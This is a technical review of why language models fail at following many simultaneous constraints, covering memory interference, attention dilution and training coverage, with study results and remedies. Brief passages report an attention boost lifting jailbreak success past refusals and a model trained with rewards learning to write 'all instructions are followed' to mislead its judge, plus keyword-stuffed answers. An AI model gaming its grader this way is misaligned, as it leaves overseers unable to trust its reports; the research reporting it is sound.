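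In the psychological studies that Wang and Sun cite, people's recall eventually stops getting much worse as outdated values are added, while the models kept getting worse. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts memory for old information. Proactive interference did more damage in all 39 models tested, whereas retroactive interference usually does more damage in people who learn pairs of items. A model's resistance to one kind was also only weakly related to its resistance to the other, which is hard to explain if both depend on a single capacity.

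### Objects with shared features

Models that take in images can make binding errors too, attaching one object's colour to another object's shape. Researchers call the task of linking each feature to the right object the binding problem.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) attributes these models' failures at simple tasks with several objects to confusion between objects that share features. People make the same kind of mistake when they see a scene only briefly. For instance, a model shown a green square and a red circle might report a green circle. If this explanation is right, a few similar objects can be harder for a model than a larger number that are easy to tell apart, so there is no fixed number of objects that a model can handle.

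The paper shares authors with Frankland and colleagues' theory that confusion between overlapping codes limits human capacity, so the resemblance between the two explanations is not independent support for either.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traces binding errors in such models to failures of internal position markers. The models use an object's marker to link its features, whatever the object looks like. The paper still described these failures as persistent in June 2025, but it is better evidence about the mechanism than about how often the models of late 2026 make these errors.

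### The n-back test

In an n-back test, a person sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. People get much worse as n increases. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) found a similar decline in GPT-3.5, even when they reworded the instructions. They tested the model only up to n = 3 and proposed the test as a standard measure of working memory in language models.

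A low score can also mean that a model is doing a different task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that weaker models drift towards an easier version of the task, so a low 3-back score may not measure memory for three letters.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, checked whether 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters were answering for a different n than the one they were given. The answers fitted a different n better in 14 of the 90 combinations of model and n, always in small models and at n = 4 or more. But all 15 models got worse as n increased. Their median sensitivity (how well they separated matches from non-matches) fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.52 at n = 6, where 0 is chance.

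Gong then trained very small transformers on the task from scratch. Those with two layers and a suitable way of marking position showed no decline. Versions that learned how to mark position scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n, and a single network trained on all values of n did equally well on each. The transformer design therefore doesn't impose the limit seen in the larger models. Gong attributes that limit to interference from other letters when a model uses what it has found, rather than to lost information.

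This result weakens the simplest capacity account, in which a transformer can hold only a few items. Models trained on ordinary text could still have a practical limit, since they may never have learned to do this task well. The task also involved recent letters rather than rules, and the small networks had no other task to learn.

### A ceiling of five or six constraints

If a test finds that a model can follow only five or six constraints at once, the model doesn't necessarily have a memory like a person's, even though that number falls between Cowan's four chunks and Miller's seven.

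Because small failure rates compound, a language model that breaks each rule about 12% of the time would appear to have a human-sized limit of five or six rules, even without a fixed capacity. If a model follows each rule independently 87.1% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of following five rules at once. At 89.1%, it has about the same chance of following six.

The resemblance to human memory also depends on choosing one half as the criterion. If the model meets each constraint 88% of the time, its chance of following every one falls to one half at 5.4 constraints. With a criterion of 10% the number would be 18, and with 90% it would be less than one.

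Data from Harada and colleagues fit independent errors on each instruction better than a fixed capacity. GPT-4o followed all its instructions 57% of the time when given five and 21% of the time when given ten, so the number it could follow in full half the time was probably about six. If six were a fixed limit, GPT-4o should have followed about 60% of the instructions when given ten, plus any it satisfied by chance. It followed 85%. If it had followed each of the ten independently at that rate, it would have followed all ten about 20% of the time, close to the observed 21%. It followed a single instruction 94% of the time, so adding instructions did some harm, but far less than a limit of six would predict.

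The human numbers also measure other things, such as how many items a person can repeat or how many variables a person can relate in one step. None of them measures how many separate rules it takes before a person breaks at least one rule in half of their attempts. A fair comparison would give people and models the same constraints, score both the same way and look at which mistakes they make.

Researchers who want a model to remember like a person have had to add a limit themselves. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that had to answer questions using only a memory of four entries. Each entry could hold a complex idea in compressed form, much like a chunk in human memory.

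## Do models fail because attention is spread too thin?

In a transformer language model, each rule competes for attention with everything else in the input. According to the dilution argument, the simplest version of the attention account, a longer list leaves less attention for each rule, until some rules have too little influence on the answer. Researchers can measure whether attention weights correlate with rule-following by comparing answers that follow the rules with answers that break them, or change the weights to test whether they cause the failures.

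### The arithmetic of dilution

An attention head is one of the parallel attention operations in a layer. At each step, it gives every available token a score, s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The weights add up to one, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token carries a rule, and its score exceeds that of each of K other tokens by Δ. Its weight is then

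1 / (1 + K × e^(−Δ)).

| Other tokens (K) | Rule's weight if Δ = 5 | Rule's weight if Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |

In a long text, the rule gets almost no attention weight with the smaller gap, but with the larger one it keeps most of the weight even among 10,000 other tokens. Increasing the gap by 2.3 is enough to offset ten times as much text.

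Rules can also dilute one another, and a larger gap between their scores and those of other tokens doesn't prevent that. If ten rule tokens have equal scores, none can have more than a tenth of the head's attention weight. With a gap of 5 and 1,000 other tokens, going from one rule token to ten cuts each one's weight from 13% to 6%.

But this arithmetic describes one head at one step. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each head computes its own attention weights, so one can put most of its weight on a word limit while another puts most on a banned word. The weights also change as the model writes, so a rule about the closing sentence can get almost no weight until the last paragraph without harm.

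A model doesn't have to attend to a rule's original tokens every time it uses the rule. An early layer can copy information about the rule into the representation of a later token, where other layers can use it. A token's effect on the answer depends on its attention weight, on what information the attention head takes from it, and on what later layers do with that information.

### Scattered attention in a small transformer

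Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained transformers on the n-back letter-matching test. Their main model had one layer with one head, so it couldn't divide the work as a large model can. They trained 50 copies for each value of n. As n rose from 1 to 6, accuracy declined and attention became more scattered. They suggested that scattered attention might cause the decline in accuracy.

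Their evidence is a correlation between accuracy and the weight on the correct letter, which rose together during training, but both would rise as a model learned the task. Their measure of scatter also includes the first n letters of each sequence, which have no letter n places back to attend to, so part of the increase in scatter may be unrelated to the difficulty of finding the right letter. Most of the transformers with more heads or a second layer scored over 95% and declined only slightly.

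Gong later tested the explanation on the 15 pretrained models whose n-back scores fell as n increased. When a model missed a match, its most important heads had usually given the correct letter at least as much weight as either neighbouring letter. A neighbour got more weight in 16% of misses at n = 2 and in 7% to 8% at n = 3 and 4. The same happened in about 10% of correct answers, so misplaced attention explains few of the misses. However, weight scattered beyond the two neighbours wouldn't show up in this comparison.

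Attention did go to the wrong place in another common error, in which a model reported a match because the same letter had appeared one place too early or too late. In more than 90% of these cases, a neighbouring position received more attention weight than the correct one. But the models' internal activations still contained the information needed to avoid the mistake. A simple classifier using those activations identified 95% of these errors as false matches at n = 2, and 86% at n = 3.

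Gong also sharpened the attention of the top three heads, which raised the models' sensitivity by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters appeared in the other positions raised it by 0.60, while removing an equally large random part made no difference. In Qwen2.5-14B, the targeted removal raised sensitivity at n = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38.

Flattening the attention of the same three heads lowered sensitivity by 0.32, so scattered attention can hurt performance, but these models' attention was already about as sharp as it needed to be. The much larger gain from removing the competing letters supports Gong's explanation that interference is the main problem. However, the tests used letters rather than instructions, and an experimenter can remove the competing letters only by knowing in advance which letter is correct.

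### Giving an instruction more weight

Researchers can also raise an instruction's attention weight directly. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add a constant, B, to the score of every instruction token in every head. This multiplies the softmax numerator for those tokens by e^B. If an instruction has 5% of a head's weight, a tenfold boost (B = 2.3) raises its share to 34%.

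Their theory treats each step of writing as a competition between rules that come from the instruction and rules that come from the rest of the text. Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step. The boost increases the influence that competing rules need in order to override the instruction by a factor of about

(m × e^B + k) / (m + k).

With a tenfold boost, the factor is 1.9 for one instruction rule and nine competing rules, and 5.5 for five of each. The boost also weakens everything else in the input, including the user's question, so if it is too large, the model may follow the instruction and ignore the question.

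The theory describes a simplified transformer. Guardieiro and colleagues tested it on a small network trained to solve logic problems and found that a larger boost made most of the predicted failures harder to provoke. They then tested Llama 3 8B on 15 tasks, using separate examples to choose the size of the boost.

| Type of task | Success with instruction alone | Success with boost |
|---|---|---|
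| Adopting an AI persona | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| Answering questions | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic language | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| Jailbreaking | 0.0% | 59.4% |

Success at jailbreaking means getting past the model's refusals, so a boost can strengthen a harmful instruction as well as a useful one. An older method, which guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention, did even better on emotions (92.7%) but worse than the plain instruction on personas (79.0%). At a high setting, a model told to sound sad focused so heavily on sadness that it never answered a question about how to define art, which is the kind of failure the theory predicts.

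These are interventions, so they are good evidence that more attention to an instruction can make a model follow it better. They don't show that too little attention is why models fail with long lists. Each task had a simple instruction, and Guardieiro and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit grows as rules are added. Boosting every rule equally takes weight only from the rest of the input. In the example with ten rules, a tenfold boost would raise each rule's weight from 6% to 9.4%, but no equal boost could raise it above 10%.

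### When a model uses a forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) compared attention in successful and failed attempts to follow instructions not to use a given word. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer 2,500 questions in one word without using the most natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model broke the rule in 5% of attempts when it would have given the banned word less than 20% of the time without the rule, and in 44% when it would have given the word at least 80% of the time.

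If inattention caused these failures, the ban should have received less attention in failed answers than in successful ones. On the questions with the strongest natural answers, the words "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention in both failures and successes. The mention of the banned word in the instruction received 1.1% in failures and 1.2% in successes.

Failures don't seem to happen because a model attends to the banned word more than to the "Do not" before it, since it did so in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The first version of the paper didn't include the comparison with successes, and without it this pattern could easily be mistaken for the cause. Rana corrected this and several other errors, and reran all the experiments.

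Successes and failures differed in the last 6 of the model's 28 layers. In failures, the feed-forward networks in those layers, which process each token's representation after attention has gathered information from other tokens, pushed harder towards the banned word. Attention pushed against the word less, even though its weights on the instruction were about the same as in successes.

To test for a cause, Rana replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state when asked the same question without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, doing this at the last layer raised the probability of the banned word by 38 percentage points. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 10 points. Replacing the attention output of several layers together might have a larger effect, and averages over all the heads could hide a few that matter.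 The experiment also tested only one small model, with one ban at a time, so it couldn't show whether many rules compete.

In 27.2% of failures, compared with 12.8% of successes, naming the banned word made it more likely than it was without the ban.

In Vasileva's results for banned letters, 70.6% of the violations came in the first fifth of the text. This is hard to explain if the ban gradually loses weight as the answer grows, but it could still have had too little weight from the start.

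### More attention to the rules, and worse answers

Too much attention to constraints may also do harm. Qi and colleagues measured attention in seven models solving maths problems with added constraints that the models' own correct answers had already met. For each attention head, they identified the tokens that together received half of the attention and measured how often these belonged to the constraints. They did so more often when the model got the problem wrong than when it got it right, and the gap widened towards the end.

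Qi and colleagues suggest that excessive attention to constraints may disrupt reasoning. But they measured attention without changing it, so failed reasoning could instead cause a model to attend more to the constraints. Their score also divides by the constraints' share of all the text so far. That share shrinks as the answer gets longer, which raises the score, so part of the gap could arise if failed answers were longer.

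The drop in accuracy itself is better established, because Qi and colleagues added the constraints experimentally. In one test, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their solutions to maths problems they had already solved. They included over 94% of the keywords on average but got only 84% of the problems right. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords, after which accuracy levelled off. If each added keyword had spread attention thinner, accuracy would more likely have kept falling. The models may instead have approached a problem differently once it came with requirements.

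Qi and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found that some contained faulty reasoning, while others had the right core solution but left out something like a unit or a boundary case. The kind of constraint mattered most in programming, where the smaller models kept 87% of their successes under a constraint on structure but 70% under one on keywords.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a much larger drop in accuracy on one question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with a ten-line prompt that instructed it to work through the situation, task, action and result. When the same method was part of a 60-line prompt for an interview-coaching app, the model answered correctly in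 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo calls this "instruction dilution" and proposes that the instructions compete for attention, but didn't measure attention. The long prompt also contained an instruction to lead with specifics. In a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and concluded that the car had to be driven there. This looks more like a conflict over whether to answer or reason first than a shortage of attention.

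### Does a rule's place in the list matter?

In Vasileva's randomly ordered lists of up to 12 rules, the correlation between a rule's position and success averaged only 0.029 in absolute value. Kutomanov and Jaroslawicz et al. both found an advantage for early rules, but it was clearest in much longer lists, so list length probably explains some of the disagreement. A simple correlation could also miss a pattern in which success is higher for the first and last rules than for those in the middle.

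In tests with up to 20 constraints, Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more often, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude followed later ones more often. But the figure for position 1 includes lists of every length, while the figure for position 20 includes only lists of 20, where models follow a smaller share of constraints anyway. This could create a false advantage for early constraints, though it can't easily explain the advantage for later ones. For Gemini and Claude, success jumped at position 19 and fell abruptly at position 20, but those swings may be noise because the last positions have the fewest answers.

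In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested order more directly by arranging the same constraints from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, and in ten orders in between. They judged difficulty by how often models failed each kind of constraint. With seven constraints, Llama 3 8B met 53.3% of them when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first. The share of answers that met all seven rose from 2.0% to 3.5%.

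Two kinds of rule account for nearly two-thirds of this gain, although they make up only a seventh of the constraints. Success at writing in a required language rose from 28% to 67%, and success at avoiding commas rose from 23% to 53%. Both kinds are among the hardest, so they moved towards the start when hard rules were put first. The two easiest kinds moved towards the end, and the model followed them less often. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model following early rules more often, an advantage that Vasileva's random order would spread evenly over all kinds. This can't explain the whole gain, because success also rose for rules about keywords and capital letters, which are relatively easy and mostly moved later.

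Zeng and colleagues link these results to attention, but they estimated how much the probability of the answer depends on each constraint's tokens rather than using attention weights. The constraints' total influence was greatest when the hardest came first, and the model generally followed the kinds of constraint with more influence more often. The researchers changed the order but only observed the influence, so they showed that order affects success but not that attention is the reason.

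They also gave the rules one at a time over a conversation and scored only the final answer. Putting the hardest rules first raised the share of constraints met from 44.5% to 70.7%, but apparently for a different reason. Each time the model revises its answer for a new rule, it can undo what it did for an earlier one, so late rules often had the advantage. Success on the easiest kind of rule, which includes adding a postscript, was 17% when those rules came early and 87% when they came late. For length rules, it was 44% early and 63% late.

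## Do models fail because training rarely showed them many constraints at once?

The argument for the training-distribution account is that almost every long list of rules a user writes is new to the model, because rules can be combined in so many ways. Vasileva's pool of 36 kinds of rule contains 630 pairs, about 1.9 million sets of six and about 1.25 billion sets of twelve. Vasileva's program would reject about 98% of the sets of twelve as incompatible, but that leaves about 25 million, each of which could come with different topics, keywords and word limits. A developer who trained a model on 100,000 of these sets would cover only 0.4% of them. Researchers can test the account directly by changing which combinations of rules a model practises without changing its size or design.

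In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of count to design a test in which a model must write a few sentences on a given topic that illustrate several skills at once, such as metaphor and red herring. They estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, used a combination of skills and topic absent from its training text. So even a 2023 model could succeed with some combinations it had never seen.

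A new set of rules also contains smaller sets that appeared in training. A request with twelve rules contains 66 pairs and 924 sets of six. If a developer drew 100,000 requests evenly from all 1.25 billion sets of twelve, the training data would include fewer than 0.01% of those sets, but each pair would appear about 10,500 times and each set of six about 47 times. The explanation therefore depends on how well a model can handle a new set after training on the smaller sets inside it.

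### What a model can learn from familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out an exact answer for kernel models, which are simple learning systems that judge a new input by its similarity to training examples. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts the inputs share. The model's output for a new combination is then a sum, with one value for each part and one for each smaller combination that appeared in training. For three parts, of which only a and b appeared together in training,

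output = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₃(c) + f₁₂(a, b).

For some tasks, no such sum gives the right answers. Suppose a model has to judge whether two items belong to the same group, and all the pairs in the test are new. A and B form one group, and D and E form another. The model must give high scores to A–B and D–E, and low scores to A–E and D–B. But each score is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, so the scores for A–B and D–E must add up to the same total as the scores for A–E and D–B.

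By analogy, a model could follow a new set of independent rules by adding up what it had learned about each one. If the rules interact, it would also need to have learned how they fit together. Suppose training had included every pair among "exactly 50 words", "five sentences" and "each sentence longer than the last", but never all three together. A kernel model would have no value for how the three fit together. If language models behave similarly, gaps in training should hurt performance more on interacting rules than on long lists of independent ones.

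Even when a sum can solve the task, the training data may lead a model to learn the wrong sum. A model may partly memorise its training examples as well as learning the general rule, which weakens its response to new combinations. It may also learn a shortcut. For instance, if every training request for bullet points also asked for a short answer, a model might write briefly whenever a user asked for bullet points.

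Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory matched the behaviour of several deep networks designed for images, on tasks that a sum can solve. They didn't test language models. Unlike kernel models, language models change their internal representations during training and can write out intermediate steps.

### Training on more than ten constraints

In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models improve when each training request contains more constraints. They started with about 30,000 requests and answers from an existing dataset, identified constraints that each answer already met, and added them to the request. Four language models then wrote new answers and voted for the best. The resulting 29,939 examples average 13.4 constraints each, and 36% have at least 15.

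They trained two small models on either the original data or the new data. They then trained some of the models further, with the share of constraints met as the reward. The test used the same tasks with 5, 10, 15 or all of their constraints. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every constraint.

| Model and training | 5 constraints | 10 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 19.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
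| Llama 3.1 8B, new data | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new data and rewards | 17.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original data | 19.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, new data | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, new data and rewards | 16.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

The new data lowered every score with five constraints and raised every score with ten or more. The training-distribution account predicts this pattern. Model size can't explain it, and better answers don't seem to either. Improving only the answers left Llama's average across all the test's measures at 27.0%, the same as with the original data, while the full method raised it to 30.5%.

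The gains are small in absolute terms. The rise from 2.5% to 7.5% probably means that the model passed 15 tasks instead of 5, since nearly all the scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 tasks at each level. Guo and colleagues also drew the test tasks from the same collection as the training examples, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request. The trained models still failed more than 80% of the tasks with five constraints, and most of those failures involved constraints that a program checked. After both stages of training, Llama met all the constraints checked by an AI judge in 83.5% of these tasks, but all the program-checked ones in only 21%.

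### New kinds of rule

A model may also fail because the individual rules are unfamiliar. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) studied this with IFBench, a benchmark of 58 kinds of constraint that the researchers kept out of training, such as including two statements for every question or writing every nth word in French. At the time, many leading models scored over 80% on IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 well-known kinds of constraint, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Unfamiliarity is only part of the reason for the lower scores, because the researchers deliberately included difficult constraints.

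They then trained models on ordinary requests with added constraints that a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each request, and answers that met more constraints earned higher rewards. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, whose constraints were part of the training, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The training carried over to IFBench's new kinds of constraint, but the model still failed there more than half the time. *VerIF* (2025) also reports that training on five types of constraint improved performance on most of the types it hadn't covered.

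Models also learned the particular numbers in the rules to some extent. If training used limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test used limits of 1 to 20, scores were lower than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range alone.

IFBench has at most two constraints per request, so it can't show whether training helps with long lists. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on up to five or six constraints at a time worked better than training on up to three, even though neither benchmark has more than three per request. This is evidence that practice with larger sets helps with smaller ones.

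Some of the improvement came from answers that met the constraints but did the task itself less well. One trained model, asked to solve a maths problem about a flower shop's prices and include certain keywords, filled its answer with repetitions of the keywords. When GPT-4.1 judged answers only on how well they dealt with the underlying requests, it preferred the ones given before the training.

### One score for a whole answer

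Models seldom produce answers that meet many constraints at once, so good training examples of this kind are hard to collect. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled several models' answers to requests with up to five constraints. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were to requests with one constraint and 2% were to requests with five. A developer who trains a model on successful answers will therefore tend to train it on requests with few constraints.

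Rewards let a model learn from its own attempts instead. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) rewarded an answer only when it met every item on a checklist, as judged by a model trained for the purpose. Its benchmark has 1,645 requests written by people, which average 6 to 10 criteria depending on the category. The training raised the share of Llama 4 Maverick's answers that met the whole checklist from 51.4% to 58.1%. Training with a reward for the share of criteria met gave 53.6%. The paper reports 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8%.

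The best reward also varied by category. Rewarding partial success worked better than all-or-nothing reward for instructions given over several turns (64.4% against 56.4%), but it lowered the model's score on complex single requests from 60.7% before training to 49.8%. Early in the project, the model also learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge, so the researchers added a criterion against this.

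An all-or-nothing reward is less useful when success is rare. A model that meets each of 12 independent rules 80% of the time will meet all 12 in about 7% of answers. In 57% of groups of eight attempts, no attempt will meet all 12. If training works by comparing attempts within a group, the model learns nothing from a group where every reward is zero.

Even a partial reward leaves the credit-assignment problem, because one score for the whole answer doesn't show which words met or broke which constraint. If a paragraph has 49 words instead of the required 50, a reward of zero counts against every word in it, including "budget", which satisfied a different constraint. A score of three out of four would be more informative, but it still wouldn't identify the sentence that was a word short.

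### Removing one constraint at a time

In September 2026, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, proposed a way to assign credit to individual words. Their method builds on distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. It works as follows:

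1. The student writes an answer to a request with all its constraints.
2. The teacher reads the same answer and computes the probability of each token, given the full request.
3. The researchers delete one constraint from the request and have the teacher compute the probabilities again. They repeat this for every constraint, so a request with eight constraints needs nine readings.
4. For each token, they subtract the log probability without a constraint from the log probability with it. If the teacher gives "budget" a 20% chance with the keyword rule and 2% without it, the difference is ln(0.20 / 0.02) = 2.3, which suggests that the word helps to meet that rule. A negative difference suggests that the token works against the rule.
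5. They add up the differences for all the constraints and limit the total, D, to between −5 and 5.
6. The student's reward for the token is ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability) + 2D. The first two terms are the ordinary distillation reward.

A student model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 16,968 requests, each with 5 to 17 constraints. Its teacher had 7 billion parameters and had already trained on the same requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint under each training method, on the MulDimIF benchmark and averaged across seven benchmarks.

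| Training of the 1.5B student | MulDimIF | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 32.3 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| Reward for the share of constraints met | 49.0 | 41.7 |
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 65.4 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary distillation | 69.5 | 47.6 |
| Removing all constraints together | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| Removing one constraint at a time | 72.9 | 51.4 |
| The 7B teacher, for comparison | 70.1 | 57.8 |

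The student beat its teacher on MulDimIF, and its lead was larger on the hardest of the benchmark's four levels (59.4% against 53.1%). But it remained well behind across all seven benchmarks taken together. The researchers had also used MulDimIF to choose the method's settings.

Every method in the table used the same requests, yet the students' MulDimIF scores ranged from 36.0% to 72.9%. Exposure to many constraints therefore isn't enough, because the gain depends heavily on the feedback the model gets about each answer during training. The all-or-nothing reward did worst here, as expected with a student that rarely succeeded at first. But with a stronger 4-billion-parameter student, that reward did slightly better on MulDimIF than the reward for partial success (74.3% against 73.1%).

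Separating the constraints accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding up the differences hides which constraint each one came from, so the student learns which words matter but not which constraint they help satisfy. The simpler method of removing all the constraints together achieved about three-quarters of the average gain over ordinary distillation. Measuring each constraint's effect with no others present worked less well, scoring 66.4% on MulDimIF and 48.7% on average. Zheng and colleagues say this is because a constraint's effect on the teacher's probabilities depends on which others are in the request.

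### Newer models and easy rules

The strongest models improved quickly between 2025 and 2026, and when Arize reran the keyword test, several could include all 500 words. More training on long lists could explain this, but so could larger models and longer reasoning, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data to separate the causes. Longer reasoning clearly contributes, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.9% on the *AdvancedIF* benchmark with minimal reasoning and 68.4% with more, without any new training. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.5% with minimal reasoning, so longer reasoning can't explain all the progress.

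*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates the effect of training data from that of model size more clearly. Training Qwen3 4B on 1,000 expert-written examples raised its score on new requests from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger scored 73.9% without this training. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows that a small amount of suitable training can make up for a large difference in size.

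Results with easy rules are harder to explain this way. Keyword rules are among the most common in training sets, yet Claude Sonnet 5 never followed all 80 of Eliav's rules, most of which required or banned a word. The model probably didn't fail for lack of training on individual rules, but it may have had little training on so many together. However, GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000 keywords, and that set of words almost certainly never appeared in its training, so even a very large new combination doesn't have to cause failure.

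### From a few constraints to many

The most direct test is to train a model on few constraints and test it on many, keeping its size fixed. *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, trained two small models on requests that mostly had either one constraint or three to five. Training on single constraints generally made the models worse at following several. Similarly, people who have long practiced the routine part of a task are prone to miss its rare exceptions. On requests with five constraints, the share of responses in which Llama 2 13B satisfied all five fell from 22.1% to 14.8%.

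Training on three to five constraints had mixed results. For Vicuna 7B, it raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 44.7% to 55.9% with two constraints, but lowered it from 30.9% to 22.3% with four. If models fail because they rarely saw many constraints in training, the largest gains should have come at three to five. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers and helped check them, so some of the examples with many constraints may have contained mistakes.

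Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) got clearer results with the *Skill-Mix* test in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They trained two models on short texts by GPT-4 that combined one, two or three skills, then tested them on combinations of up to five. The table shows how often Mistral 7B got full marks in at least one of three attempts, using skills that had appeared only on their own in training.

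| Training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| One skill | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| One or two skills | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| One to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Training on texts that combined up to three skills also helped the model combine four or five, which it had not been trained to do. The number of examples doesn't explain this. Llama 2 13B got full marks on 11% of four-skill tasks after training on 8,000 texts, including about 2,000 with three skills, but on only 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills. The improvement was also clear when Claude 3 Opus regraded the answers, so it doesn't merely reflect GPT-4's preference for its own style.

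Training slowed the decline without removing it. Before training, Mistral's success rate with three skills was about a sixth of its rate with two, and after training it was a little over half. The model had practised combining two skills and combining three, so the remaining drop can't be explained by unfamiliarity with either number. Part of the drop may come from the test, which caps the answer at one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so some skills have to share a sentence.

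Guo and colleagues ran a similar test, training versions of the same model on requests with at most 5, 10 or 15 constraints. Each version tended to do best when the number of constraints was closest to what it had seen in training, while the version trained on the full dataset did reasonably well at every level. This supports the account, but requests with more constraints also give a model more practice overall. With 30,000 requests, a limit of five allows at most 150,000 constraints, while the full dataset has about 400,000.

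The account's most specific prediction is that a model will follow a familiar set of rules but fail with an equally difficult new set of the same size. Zhao and colleagues found evidence against this. After training on up to three skills, Mistral's success rate at combining three rose from 5% to 34% for skills it had practised combining, and from 8% to 49% for skills it had only practised alone. The skills practised alone may be easier to combine, but the model evidently learned something general about combining skills and didn't need practice with each particular set.

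## Which remedies work, and what do they show about the cause?

Users and developers can also try to improve rule-following without training the model, by changing the prompt or giving the model another attempt. These remedies also test the three accounts. Splitting up the work should help most if capacity is the limit, and reminders should help most if attention is. If models lack practice, making an unfamiliar request look more like a familiar one should help most.

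### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. The first was to ask the model to plan before writing, while a control group had the same output limit but no request for a plan. With k rules, models followed each rule about 93.0% × 0.948^(k − 1) of the time without the plan and 90.2% × 0.952^(k − 1) with it. Both formulas give 64% at eight rules. The strongest model did slightly worse when asked to plan, as its rate of following every rule at once fell below 50% at seven rules instead of eight.

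If the capacity account is right, writing a plan should help with interacting rules, because the model can settle on sentence lengths before choosing words. Asking for a plan produced no gain, but this is only weak evidence against the account. Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro often reasoned at length without being asked, so the request may have added little, and one of the three models wrote a plan only 56% of the time.

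Raising the output limit made more difference than the plan. The higher limit alone moved DeepSeek's half-success point from three rules to five. But none of the three accounts is about running out of room to write, so this gain doesn't favour any of them.

In the self-correction test, the model received its own answer and had to check and revise it. The all-satisfied rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude. Vasileva notes that the gain was largest where individual rules failed most often. DeepSeek may also have benefited from a second output allowance, since it had often reached its output limit the first time.

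The third remedy was to generate five answers and count a success if any of them met every rule. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time, a gain of 53 percentage points. Vasileva's three models should have gained 51 to 54 points at best, but they gained only 22 to 24.

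The shortfall arises because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but five attempts raise its success rate only to about 49%, because the extra attempts don't help with the half it can't do. The five answers to a request nearly always differed in wording, but when one failed, the others tended to fail too.

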